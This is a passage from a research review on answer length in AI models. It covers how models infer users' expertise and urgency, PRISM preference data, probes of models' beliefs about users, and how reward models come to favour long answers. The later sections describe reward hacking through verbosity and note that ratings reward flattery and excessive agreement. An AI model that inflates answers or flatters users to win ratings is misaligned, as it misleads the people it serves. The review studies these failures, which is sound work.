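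*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tested how well a model can infer a user's expertise. Forty people, mostly students, asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1 then estimated each rating from the wording of the question and ten of the same person's earlier questions with their ratings. Its estimates were off by 0.49 levels on average. Adding the rhythm of the person's typing reduced the error to 0.40.

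The best rival method was off by 1.16 levels, but that comparison makes the result look more impressive than it is. About half the questions came from self-described novices, so always guessing "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95 levels. GPT-4.1 also did worse when the ten examples came from other people, and an assistant has no rated examples from a new user.

A question's wording can mislead about the user's expertise. One person asked the chatbot to "tell me everything" about two ways of scheduling a computer's tasks. From the wording alone, GPT-4.1 took this person for a novice who wanted an overview, but they had rated themselves an expert. A chemistry beginner asked about "IR and Raman activity" and typed so fluently that they seemed proficient from the typing alone. People can copy technical terms from an assignment without understanding them, and experts can ask broad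 questions because they are quick to type.

Knowing the user's level of expertise seems to help. Sixteen of the participants later scored new answers to their old questions on a scale out of five. Answers averaged 3.59 when written without information about expertise, 4.01 when written using the person's self-rated expertise, and 3.98 when written using the inferred level. Using self-rated expertise raised satisfaction from 3.60 to 4.08 for novices and from 3.52 to 4.28 for experts, but hardly changed it for people in the middle, evidently because the default answer already suited them. Only 25 of these questions came from experts, and the answers differed in vocabulary and complexity as well as detail.

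When a user's vocabulary doesn't clearly show how much they know, a brief explanation may be a low-risk precaution. Li and colleagues describe a study in which a chatbot that gave advice on laptops added a one-sentence explanation of each technical term. Novices felt they learned more, and experts' ratings did not change. Longer guidance is riskier, since other experiments found that it can hinder people who already know the subject.

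### Signs of hurry and distress

Phrases such as "I have five minutes" suggest the answer should come first and be easy to act on. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, one participant preferred a direct chatbot when they needed an answer quickly and a conversational one when their situation was complex. A situation can be both urgent and complex, as when someone has ten minutes to decide whether to sign a lease. "Quick question" is weaker evidence of urgency, because many people write it out of politeness.

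Distress is harder to interpret because someone who is upset may want advice, reassurance or a chance to keep talking. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) reports that some people wanted more questions so they could explain a complicated situation. Others found the conversation too long, and one said their source of stress "was basic and didn't need to have that many turns". The seriousness of the problem may therefore be a better guide than the person's distress.

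Counsellors often respond to distress with very few words. In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) studied minimal responses, such as "I see" or "that sounds difficult", which show attention without interrupting. These responses made up 21 percent of counsellors' turns in transcripts of face-to-face sessions and 4 to 5 percent in two collections of text chats. In four collections of counselling dialogues written by language models, they made up at most about one in every 4,500 turns.

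Qi then selected moments where a human counsellor had given a minimal response and asked models to write the next turn. With a general request, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response in the Chinese or Japanese dialogues, and its Chinese replies were about 25 times as long as the counsellors'. When Qi instructed it to favour a minimal response if the client was still expressing feelings or experiences, it gave one 97 percent of the time in Chinese and 82 percent in Japanese.

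GPT-5.4 could therefore write brief replies but did not do so without the instruction. The experiment does not show whether the instruction helped it identify when to be brief, because every test case called for a brief reply. A model that always replied "I see" would have scored 100 percent. Testing this would require cases in which the client had finished and needed a fuller reply.

The cue may be simple. In the English transcripts, some clients' turns ended in a hyphen where the counsellor had interrupted them, and Qi suggests that this helped a model detect that a brief reply was appropriate. Training also made a difference, as a model trained on human counselling dialogues in Japanese gave minimal responses 83 percent of the time. But when two other language models graded the replies for quality, GPT-5.4's average in Chinese fell from 2.23 to 0.41 after its replies became brief, and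 the human counsellors scored only 0.46. A developer who relied on those grades in training would make the model's replies longer again.

### The medium and the operator

A spoken request may be a cue for a shorter answer, because listeners cannot skim. In *Keep it Short* (Haas, Rietzler and colleagues, 2022), 72 people made eight requests to a voice assistant. They found short replies about as useful and likeable as full sentences, and more efficient, especially after commands. But in *Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures* (2024), people who asked about their own health data found full sentences less ambiguous than short replies and equally efficient, although they took longer to hear. If someone asks for last night's heart rate, "62" could be the average or the lowest reading.

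The use of a phone or code editor is a weaker cue. Long answers are awkward to read on a small screen, but the user may have an hour to read on a train. People using a code editor often want working code with little commentary, but students doing homework there may want more explanation.

Operator instructions can be commands as well as cues. "Answer in three sentences" sets a limit, while "you are a tutor on a course website" indicates who the users probably are. Models respond strongly to both. Abukar and colleagues' instructions for their lively and methodical versions emphasised a manner of speaking, yet the lively version's replies were over 60 percent longer. An operator who only wants a friendlier assistant may therefore get a wordier one. Operators also write for their typical customer, and a professional engineer who visits the course website may not want a tutorial.

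### The reaction to the previous answer

After the first reply, the user can react to an answer, which is easier than describing the ideal one in advance. "Shorter" is the clearest reaction, though it may be unclear whether it applies only to that answer or to all later ones. A user who asks "Why?" usually wants more depth on the last point, but may instead doubt it and need evidence more than background. When a user repeats a question, the answer often missed the point or made it hard to find, so a longer version of the same answer would probably make things worse.

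Li and colleagues built a test in which four simulated users reveal fourteen preferences through their reactions over 99 sessions. One of these preferences is whether replies should be terse or detailed. Two people checked a sample of the reactions and agreed that 99.3 percent conveyed the intended preference, so an attentive reader could have learned from them. But models that used memory systems to search earlier sessions were no better at choosing the right behaviour than models with no memory. Even models given the correct preference often had trouble departing from their usual behaviour. Unlike the simulated users, who always revealed what they wanted, a real user might leave without reacting.

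Silence is especially easy to misread. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten people directly answered a health assistant's clarifying questions. People said they did not always notice the questions or consider them essential. Without that explanation, an assistant might wrongly conclude that they had lost interest. People tended to scan the longer answers of a second assistant, but when asked, they said they valued the length, so skimming is not clear evidence that an answer was too long.

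### Personality and the wish to think things through

Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy thinking *need for cognition*. The evidence that Li and colleagues review gives little support to their assumption that people with more of it prefer detailed answers. In a study of a music recommender, access to an explanation of each song made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. Some people with a high need called the explanations unnecessary, and they may have preferred to work out the reasons for themselves.

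Other personality traits are no better at predicting the length a user wants. Li and colleagues report that personality did not predict preferred reply length in Haas's voice-assistant study. Abukar and colleagues found no reliable link between personality and how much people wrote or how many questions they asked. More extraverted participants wrote slightly longer messages, but this could easily have been chance. In *Social Interactions Mediated by the Internet and the Big-Five* (2023), more extraverted people typed longer answers to a chatbot, but talkative people don't necessarily want long replies.

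Abukar and colleagues found that people who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to trust the lively, wordier version more than the methodical one. They may have trusted it for its warmth rather than its length. Personality is also already a weak cue, and an assistant would have to infer it first, which adds another chance of error.

### What models represent about their users

Researchers can look for traces of these inferences inside a model. A *probe* is a simple program that predicts something, such as the user's education, from the model's activations, which are numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on an open Llama 2 model with invented conversations. The probes identified the invented users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94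 to 98 percent accuracy. With 19 real people, average accuracy was 78 percent after six turns for the three attributes the researchers could check.

The drop may be partly because invented users reveal themselves too plainly. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on messages in which users stated their attributes outright. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations reached about 0.7. These probes predicted the model's own estimate of the user, which may be wrong about the actual person.

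A more basic objection, from Garg (2026) in *How High Is 0.6?*, is that a successful probe shows that a model has worked something out only if the probe does better than a prediction from the words alone. For example, a program that merely looks for certain words can guess that a user who mentions grandchildren is fairly old. Garg applied this standard to four influential probing studies, one of which concerned users' demographics, and found that some of their claims held but that the input text largely explained others. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even if the model only carries information about how people write and has not worked out who they are. Consistent with this, probes of a small Llama model in *It's How You Ask* (2026) identified a message's style of phrasing 99 percent of the time but the gender of the name signed below it only 72 percent of the time.

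Changing the activations gives stronger evidence that models can use such information. When Chen and colleagues shifted them towards one kind of user or another, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users in 93 to 100 percent of cases. Holmov and colleagues could change a Llama model's answers to questions about the user 78 percent of the time, but the same changes altered 37 percent of its answers about other attributes. These interventions show that activations can affect answers, but not how strongly they do so in ordinary conversation.

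There is much less evidence about length. One of Chen's participants noticed that answers became "much shorter" after a change to the education level or socioeconomic status, which would be a form of unequal treatment if it happened routinely. Education is also a poor guide to what someone needs at a given moment. *ELI-Why* (2025) uses a reader's highest degree to represent the kind of explanation they need, but the engineer needs a different kind during an outage at two in the morning than on a quiet afternoon.

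## Do people want longer answers, and how much do they differ?

On average, people rate longer answers higher, but they differ in how strongly they do so. An assistant therefore can't ignore most of these cues and simply write more. It can learn very little about any one person's taste from a few conversations, and a high rating doesn't guarantee that the answer helped.

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to language models. 1,500 people answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI model, then rated models' answers in conversation (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Each rating carries a code for the person who gave it, so researchers can compare what people said they wanted with what they later rated highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of the rated answers, which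 21 models gave to 1,396 people in late 2023.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Each person held up to seven conversations, with a median of six. Some were about any topic the person chose, some about their values and some about a controversial topic. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt. The person rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which corresponded to a hidden score from 1 to 100.

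It would be misleading to put all the ratings together and check whether long answers scored higher. Some people give everything a high score, and some questions invite answers that are both long and satisfying. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the answers that one person received to one prompt. In simplified form, their formula is

rating = conversation + model + position + sum of (weight × feature) + error

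The conversation term accounts for what the answers have in common, including the question, the person's generosity and their mood that day. The model term removes each model's general advantage, so that length isn't credited for the quality of a good model that happens to be wordy. The position term accounts for the order of the answers on the screen. The remaining differences determine the weights on twelve features of the text, such as its length, its use of lists and how closely it matches the prompt.

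Length had the largest weight. An answer longer by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between answers to the same prompt, scored 5.56 points higher. The formula uses the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 60 to 120. Relevance to the prompt raised the score by 3.69 points and lists and headings by 1.93, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered it by 2.14. The scores for a single prompt typically spanned 52 points, so length explains only a small part of why people preferred one answer to another.

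This comparison cannot show that adding words raises a score, because nobody lengthened or shortened the answers. A longer answer may have contained a useful fact that none of the twelve features captures. When people rated pairs of answers from the same model later in each conversation, the weight on length was only 1.84 points. Differences between models that the formula did not adjust for may therefore have inflated the first figure.

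The answers were also very short. *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the original researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words. The median answer in the re-analysis had 57 words, and about 13 percent of answers stopped mid-sentence because they reached a fixed limit. The ratings therefore suggest that people tend to prefer 80 words to 40, but can't show whether they prefer 800 to 400.

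The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those where people could talk about anything they liked. A long message is therefore some evidence that the user will welcome a longer answer, but the average weight was large enough that people who wrote fairly short prompts still tended to prefer longer answers. An assistant can use both prompt length and topic without knowing the user's history.

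People also saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. These links were weak, with standardised coefficients of about 0.09, or 0.15 to 0.16 in a second version of the analysis. Nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate. The survey also combined "factual and informative" in one item, and an 80-word answer can easily be more informative than a 40-word one. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people mistook length for accuracy or correctly noticed that they had learned more.

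### What people say they want

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which researchers infer from their choices. Before their conversations, the people in PRISM rated the importance of general qualities such as factuality, creativity, safety and helpfulness. Length was not on the list, so Chen and colleagues could test whether these ratings predict people's preferences about length.

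People's priorities were linked to the qualities they rewarded, but only when the researchers measured those qualities by other people's opinions of each model. Someone who put factuality first, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found factual. When the researchers instead used features of the text, such as counting cautionary phrases to measure safety, people who called a quality important did not reliably reward it more. People may therefore know which qualities they value without knowing which features of a text give them the impression of those qualities.

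How important people rated each priority relative to the others did not predict how much they rewarded length. Their absolute ratings did predict this somewhat, mainly because people who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less. This link was unexpected and would need confirmation in other data.

People's written comments were more useful. They could leave comments after each conversation, and a program that searched these for requests about length found that 24 percent of people had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7 percent for shorter ones. It is unsurprising that more people wanted more detail, given the 50-word limit.

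People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. Under the formula, the weight on length would fall by about 6 points for someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, enough to cancel the average reward. Few people came close to that, and a more typical difference between people changed the weight by 0.78 points. The pattern held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so remembering that someone had complained "too long" would have helped an assistant predict that person's next ratings.

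The program identified requests poorly, which limits how precisely these results describe people. It missed about four in five of the requests that a human coder identified, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Requests also had no detectable link to the weight on length in the same conversation, possibly because people who complained about length had often just chosen a long answer that they liked best despite its length.

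When Kirk and colleagues showed people the descriptions of an ideal AI model that they had written two years earlier, 92 percent said the text still reflected their preferences. Over those two years, the share of these people who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent. But even stable self-descriptions can be a poor guide to behaviour, because someone can sincerely ask for concise answers for years and still choose the longer one whenever two appear side by side.

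People can also misjudge the reasons for their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them write. Afterwards, people ranked urgency as the most important of four considerations, but their choices were predicted by the effort of writing the email, not by urgency. A rule based on people's stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of choices, one that weighted all four considerations equally predicted 58.9 percent, and one based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3 percent.

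Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong, because effort came a close second in the stated rankings and the gap in accuracy was under four percentage points. Still, 66 percent of people's reflections after the task mentioned urgency, compared with 20 percent of the explanations they gave as they chose. Someone who says "I want short answers when I'm busy" may also be stating a plausible theory about themselves, so an assistant should check it against what they do.

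People may also ask for less text when something else, such as jargon, is bothering them. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), 16 people could adjust the complexity of a model's answers with a slider. When they lowered the complexity, 12 wanted shorter answers, but all 16 wanted less jargon. Thirteen complained that an ordinary chatbot was inconsistent and sometimes gave too much or too little information or jargon. Seven eventually typed the level they wanted into the chat, four of them before they had seen the slider, so some people state such preferences once an answer has annoyed them.

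### Why a stable taste is hard to detect

Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in how much they reward length. To compare people who use the scale differently, they divided the weight each person gave to length by the spread of that person's ratings. The average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter answers when other features are equal.

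The estimate of how much people differ in their lasting taste for long answers hardly changed after allowing for prompt length and type of conversation. This suggests that the differences don't simply reflect habits in what people ask, such as always writing long prompts. In 100 simulated sets of ratings in which people did not differ at all, none produced evidence nearly as strong as the real data. A second method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result, so the case for lasting differences depends on the statistical model being roughly right.

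The weight each person put on length also varied between their conversations, again with a standard deviation of 0.17. By the same calculation, people would prefer shorter answers in about 17 percent of conversations, even though only 9 percent of people prefer them in general. The occasion therefore seems to matter about as much as the person. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from older research on how assistants should communicate. In most of those studies, the better style depended on the task, the circumstances or the person's existing knowledge.

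The differences between people appear to be real, but individual estimates of them are almost useless with so little data. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves, estimated the weights for each half, and compared the two sets. The correlation between them averaged about 0.02 over the twelve features, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76.

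People's tastes may still differ despite such a low correlation, because each estimate uses only half of a person's six conversations. Those three conversations give about a dozen ratings, and each rating depends on much besides length. In simulations where people's tastes differed as much as the researchers had estimated, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. At that level, noise contributes about 22 times as much variation to the estimates as taste does. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of conversations, the two would contribute equally after roughly 65 conversations of this kind.

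The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation they had held back. They started with a *pooled model*, which is fitted to everyone's data and uses no information specific to the person. It was right for 65.8 percent of pairs. They added personal information to it, and separately tried a more flexible pooled model.

| Change to the original pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
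|---|---|
| Add requests and other concrete comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add which models the person liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Add the person's estimated weights on text features | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
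| Use a more flexible pooled model without personal information | +1.11 |

Adding people's comments, the most helpful personal information, corrected the prediction for about one more pair in every 770, while using the more flexible pooled model corrected one in every 90. The gain from comments is uncertain because the researchers made twelve comparisons without adjusting for the chance that one would look good by luck. Some personal information made predictions worse, probably because the model found patterns in the training data that did not hold for other people.

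Noise is only part of the explanation. Two people with weights of 0.1 and 0.4 on length would both choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers, so knowing which weight a person has often doesn't change the prediction. Personal information helps most with the minority who prefer shorter answers, and with close decisions where length competes with another feature. Such conflicts are rare among answers of around 57 words. An assistant that has hundreds of conversations with someone and can write anything from one line to five pages has more to learn about their preferences and more chances to use what it learns, but PRISM can't be used to measure how much this would help.

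### The same people two years later

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back for a new experiment, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four versions of an open Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model. The researchers had trained another on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings in a way that also let it adjust to each individual. The fourth had a description of the person in its instructions.

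When people saw one reply from each version, they chose the individually adjusted model 31.8 percent of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 percent, the ordinary model 22.0 percent, and the one with the written description 17.7 percent. After full conversations, people rated the individually adjusted model only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained on everyone's ratings. Most of the improvement evidently came from learning what people in general like, which fits the re-analysis.

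People's general preference was partly for longer replies. First replies from the two trained models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 262 for the one with the written description. Each additional 100 characters, or about fifteen to twenty words, multiplied the odds that people would choose a reply by 1.57. If four replies were otherwise equally attractive, making one 100 characters longer would raise its chance of being chosen from 25 to about 34 percent.

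When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings shrank a lot, while the individually adjusted model kept a clear lead over the ordinary one. The written description no longer did worse in people's choices and rankings, apart from differences small enough to be chance. The shorter replies it led to had apparently hidden whatever benefit it brought. A developer comparing two ways of personalising an assistant could therefore pick the worse one simply because it produces longer replies.

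People rated replies with specific content higher than equally long replies with general remarks. Specificity predicted ratings better than any other trait the researchers measured. This may partly explain why people like longer answers, which have more room for specifics. People also gave higher ratings to flattery and excessive agreement. Developers train reward models on ratings like these, so a model can learn to please people in ways that do not serve them.

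Different ways of measuring a person's preferences also give different results. When people both scored and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods agreed on the favourite only 69 percent of the time. These judgements agreed with behaviour, such as which model a person spoke to first or wrote to most, only 30 to 39 percent of the time, so an assistant that takes a long conversation as a sign of approval will often be wrong.

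### Does a high rating mean a better answer?

People usually rate answers without checking them, so their ratings depend on how convincing the answers seem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether length alone makes answers more convincing. In the main experiment, 179 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with only a statement of confidence, about nine words in all. Others had a short explanation of around 24 to 34 words or a long one of around 64 to 115.

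Different people saw the same answer with explanations of different lengths, and the researchers balanced which explanation went with which question. This design can therefore show the effect of the explanation, which PRISM cannot. Short explanations made people more confident than bare statements did, and long explanations made them more confident still.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 75 to 78 percent on the same measure, so they contained useful information about errors that the longer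 explanations did not convey.

The experiment was difficult for participants because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were likely to get wrong, most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and they weren't allowed to look anything up in the trivia part. The reviewer auditing invoice dates could check each step of a long explanation against the code and might catch an error that a one-line answer would hide. But when readers can't check an answer, added length can make them more confident in it than they should be.

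Longer answers are not always more persuasive. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a chatbot argued against an expert recommendation on a city's flood budget. Its answers were about 21 words longer when it used analogies from a person's job or hobbies. In a neutral tone, these answers were less persuasive than the plain version, perhaps because the analogies added no information about the budget and diluted the arguments. The researchers changed the content along with the length, so their result does not contradict Steyvers and colleagues. It does suggest that added text has to look like support for the answer in order to persuade.

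A moderate length might help people notice mistakes. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems, seven of which had a wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 54 percent of the errors in medium-length answers, 25 percent in short ones and 31 percent in long ones. But each problem had an answer of only one length, so each estimate depends on two or three wrong answers, and the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot. Even the longest answer had only 150 words, so this is weak evidence for any particular length.

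### Reading, understanding and satisfaction

The answers in a tutoring study were much longer. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between students on an undergraduate AI course and a tutor built on GPT-4o mini. They found 1,718 occasions on which a student was still confused after an answer. They then compared the length of the tutor's next answer, which averaged 442 words, with how the student replied.

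For each additional 100 words in an answer, the odds that the student's next message showed understanding were about 20 percent lower, and the odds that it showed more confusion were about 10 percent higher. Students showed understanding 11.7 percent of the time overall, so 20 percent lower odds would reduce that to about 9.6 percent. The observed rate was 16.2 percent after the shortest quarter of answers and 6.1 percent after the longest quarter.

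The long answers may not have caused the students' confusion. A difficult problem may produce both a long answer and continued confusion, and the researchers could not measure how difficult each problem was. They also counted students as understanding if they moved to a new topic without expressing confusion, though some of these students may have given up. In more than 60 percent of cases, the next message showed neither understanding nor confusion, so this method probably missed most of what students learned.

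Content seemed to matter too. After controlling for length, the odds that a student's reply showed understanding were about twice as high when the answer contained an analogy, comparison or example. Only 5 percent of answers contained one, and again the tutor did not assign them at random. Still, the result is a reason to treat length and depth separately. A confused student may need a good example more than another paragraph of explanation, though only an experiment that varies examples and length separately could confirm this.

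People can also find an answer more helpful but harder to understand, so helpfulness ratings alone can miss a drawback. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with help from either a standard assistant or a wordier one that adapted to their expertise. They rated the wordier assistant higher for helpfulness (3.08 against 2.84) but lower for ease of understanding (3.46 against 3.61). The differences are small, and the adapted answers differed in more than length.

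Satisfaction may also depend more on the conversation than on the final answer. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, 24 people used a chatbot that either answered at once or first asked three, five or seven questions. On open-ended topics, average satisfaction out of 5 was 3.64 for immediate answers and 3.44, 3.57 and 4.33 after three, five and seven questions. Only the seven-question score differed reliably from the score for immediate answers, and it came from just twelve conversations. On more factual topics, immediate answers scored highest, at 4.36.

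Outsiders who read the conversations saw little difference in quality. The people who had asked the questions may have gained something that only they could judge, such as a chance to work out what they wanted to know, or they may just have enjoyed the attention. The study can't separate these explanations. It also varied the number of turns instead of the length of each answer, so it provides little evidence on whether an assistant should give longer answers.

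In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, the health study where people valued long answers but tended to scan them, participants also compared two assistants. Six preferred the one that gave shorter answers and asked about their situation, three preferred the one that gave longer answers, and one had no preference. Those who chose the longer answers called them comprehensive and usually stopped after one or two turns. In an earlier round with different assistants, people more often read the whole answer.

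These interviews had only about ten people in each round, so they can show that people say one thing and do another, but not how common this is. A developer who relied only on what these people said about length would keep the answers long, even though readers were overlooking questions in the middle or at the end.

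## Why does training produce one default length?

Developers train assistants on ratings like these, so a modest average preference for longer answers can turn into a habit of giving everyone long answers. This can happen when a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, so training favours answers for being long. It can also happen when the reward model lacks information about why people want different lengths and has to rank answers the same way for everyone.

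The resulting default is the length a model gives to a particular request regardless of who sent it. This length varies between requests because the reward model's input includes the request, so the reward model can learn that "What is the capital of France?" needs a shorter answer than "How do I get my deposit back from my landlord?"

### How length becomes a shortcut

In the first mechanism, raters choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one. The reward model learns to predict their choices partly from length, which is much easier to detect than a correct explanation. The assistant can then easily raise its score in training by adding words.

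*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured each of these steps with a small Llama model and three collections of preference data. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, following instructions that made one better than the other.

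| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 55.7 percent of the time. But the reward model trained on those choices gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. After training with these scores, the assistant's answers were more than twice as long.

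To see why a small imbalance had such a large effect, Singhal and colleagues tracked how strongly the reward model favoured one answer in each pair during training. For most pairs, its preference stayed close to even. When it strongly favoured one answer, it usually chose the longer one, even if the shorter one was labelled better. It had apparently learned about length from a few easy examples and learned little from the rest.

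For the last row of the table, the researchers grouped answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and measured how much training raised the average score within each group. On WebGPT, training raised the overall score by 0.82 points but only by 0.02 points within the groups, so nearly all of the improvement came from writing longer answers. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, perhaps because the answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

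### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what an answer said:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

For WebGPT, the length-only reward gave an answer a score of 1 if it met the target of 156 tokens and 0.5 if it had 78 or 234, whether or not it was correct. OpenAI models acting as simulated raters then compared the trained assistant's answers with those it gave before training. The assistant trained on length alone won 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. The assistant trained with the ordinary reward models won 58, 58 and 63 percent.

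A preference for long answers among the simulated raters can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length formula produced answers that averaged only 118 tokens, about half as long as those from the ordinary reward model, but won almost as often. The longest of eight answers from the untrained assistant averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of the time.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may account for the difference. Without it, the length formula's win rate fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other odd text, so the assistant has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. The extra words may therefore have been useful. The test instead casts doubt on the reward models of the time, which had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons and did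 no better than a formula that counts tokens.

### Hidden context

Even a reward model with no length bias can produce a single default length. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the standard the rater was applying.

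The earlier formula for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the gap between the scores of a long answer L and a short answer S, r(L) − r(S), equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer L.

Suppose 100 people ask "Why does my test fail?" Sixty are students who want the long answer, and forty are engineers who want the short one. Everyone chooses correctly for themselves, but the data do not record who is who. The long answer therefore wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the scores that fit this best differ by

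r(L) − r(S) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The long answer ranks first for all 100 people, including the 40 who don't want it. A million more comparisons would only make the 60 percent figure more precise. More careful raters wouldn't help either, because nobody has made a mistake.

Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. With a drift penalty of weight β, the assistant that scores best in training multiplies its original odds of writing L instead of S by e^(0.41/β). If it originally wrote both equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so it gives the long answer 98 percent of the time. A β of 1 would preserve the 60–40 split, but the assistant would choose at random for each person, so only 52 percent of people would get the length they wanted, compared with about 60 percent if everyone got the long answer.

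A choice between two answers also doesn't record how much each person cares. Suppose a student gains one point from getting the long answer instead of the short one, while an engineer loses five during an outage. Giving everyone the long answer would lower the average score by 1.4 points, but the long answer would still win most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the students who need the money.

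When there are more than two answers, the majority's favourite does not always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned ranking follows the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. If the developers add a clumsily worded version of the short answer, students might rank the three answers long, short, clumsy, and engineers might rank them short, clumsy, long. The long answer then beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. The short answer beats the long one 40 percent of the time and the clumsy one every time, for an average of 70 percent. The learned ranking now puts the short answer first for every user, although nobody's preference between the original two has changed.

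The default length can therefore depend on which other answers happened to be in the comparisons. Raters who understand the rule also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the students claimed to prefer the clumsy answer to the short one, the long answer would come first again.

If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit. The wish for a long or short answer is different because it raises the value of one answer and lowers the value of the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only such comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case. Asking raters to put a number on each answer's value would help, but each answer would still get one score for everyone.

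They propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of missing information. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. When trained on both kinds of judgement, one version attributed 47 percent of the variation in scores to hidden context, compared with 11 percent when trained on the helpfulness judgements alone and 23 percent on the harmlessness judgements alone. A similar model might detect that people disagree about how long the answer to "Why does my test fail?" should be, but it could not identify which of them were engineers.

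Length bias and hidden context can also reinforce each other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that reducing many context-dependent wishes to a single score loses most of the detail but preserves simple features such as verbosity. If students want a long answer for its explanation and reviewers want one for its evidence, both groups choose long answers, so length may predict the pooled data better than either explanation or evidence does.

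### How much of an answer is the answer?

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave factual questions to 12 language models. Nearly all the models wrote responses much longer than the reference answers, most of which came from people. On one collection of search queries, the reference answers averaged 23 tokens and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 128.

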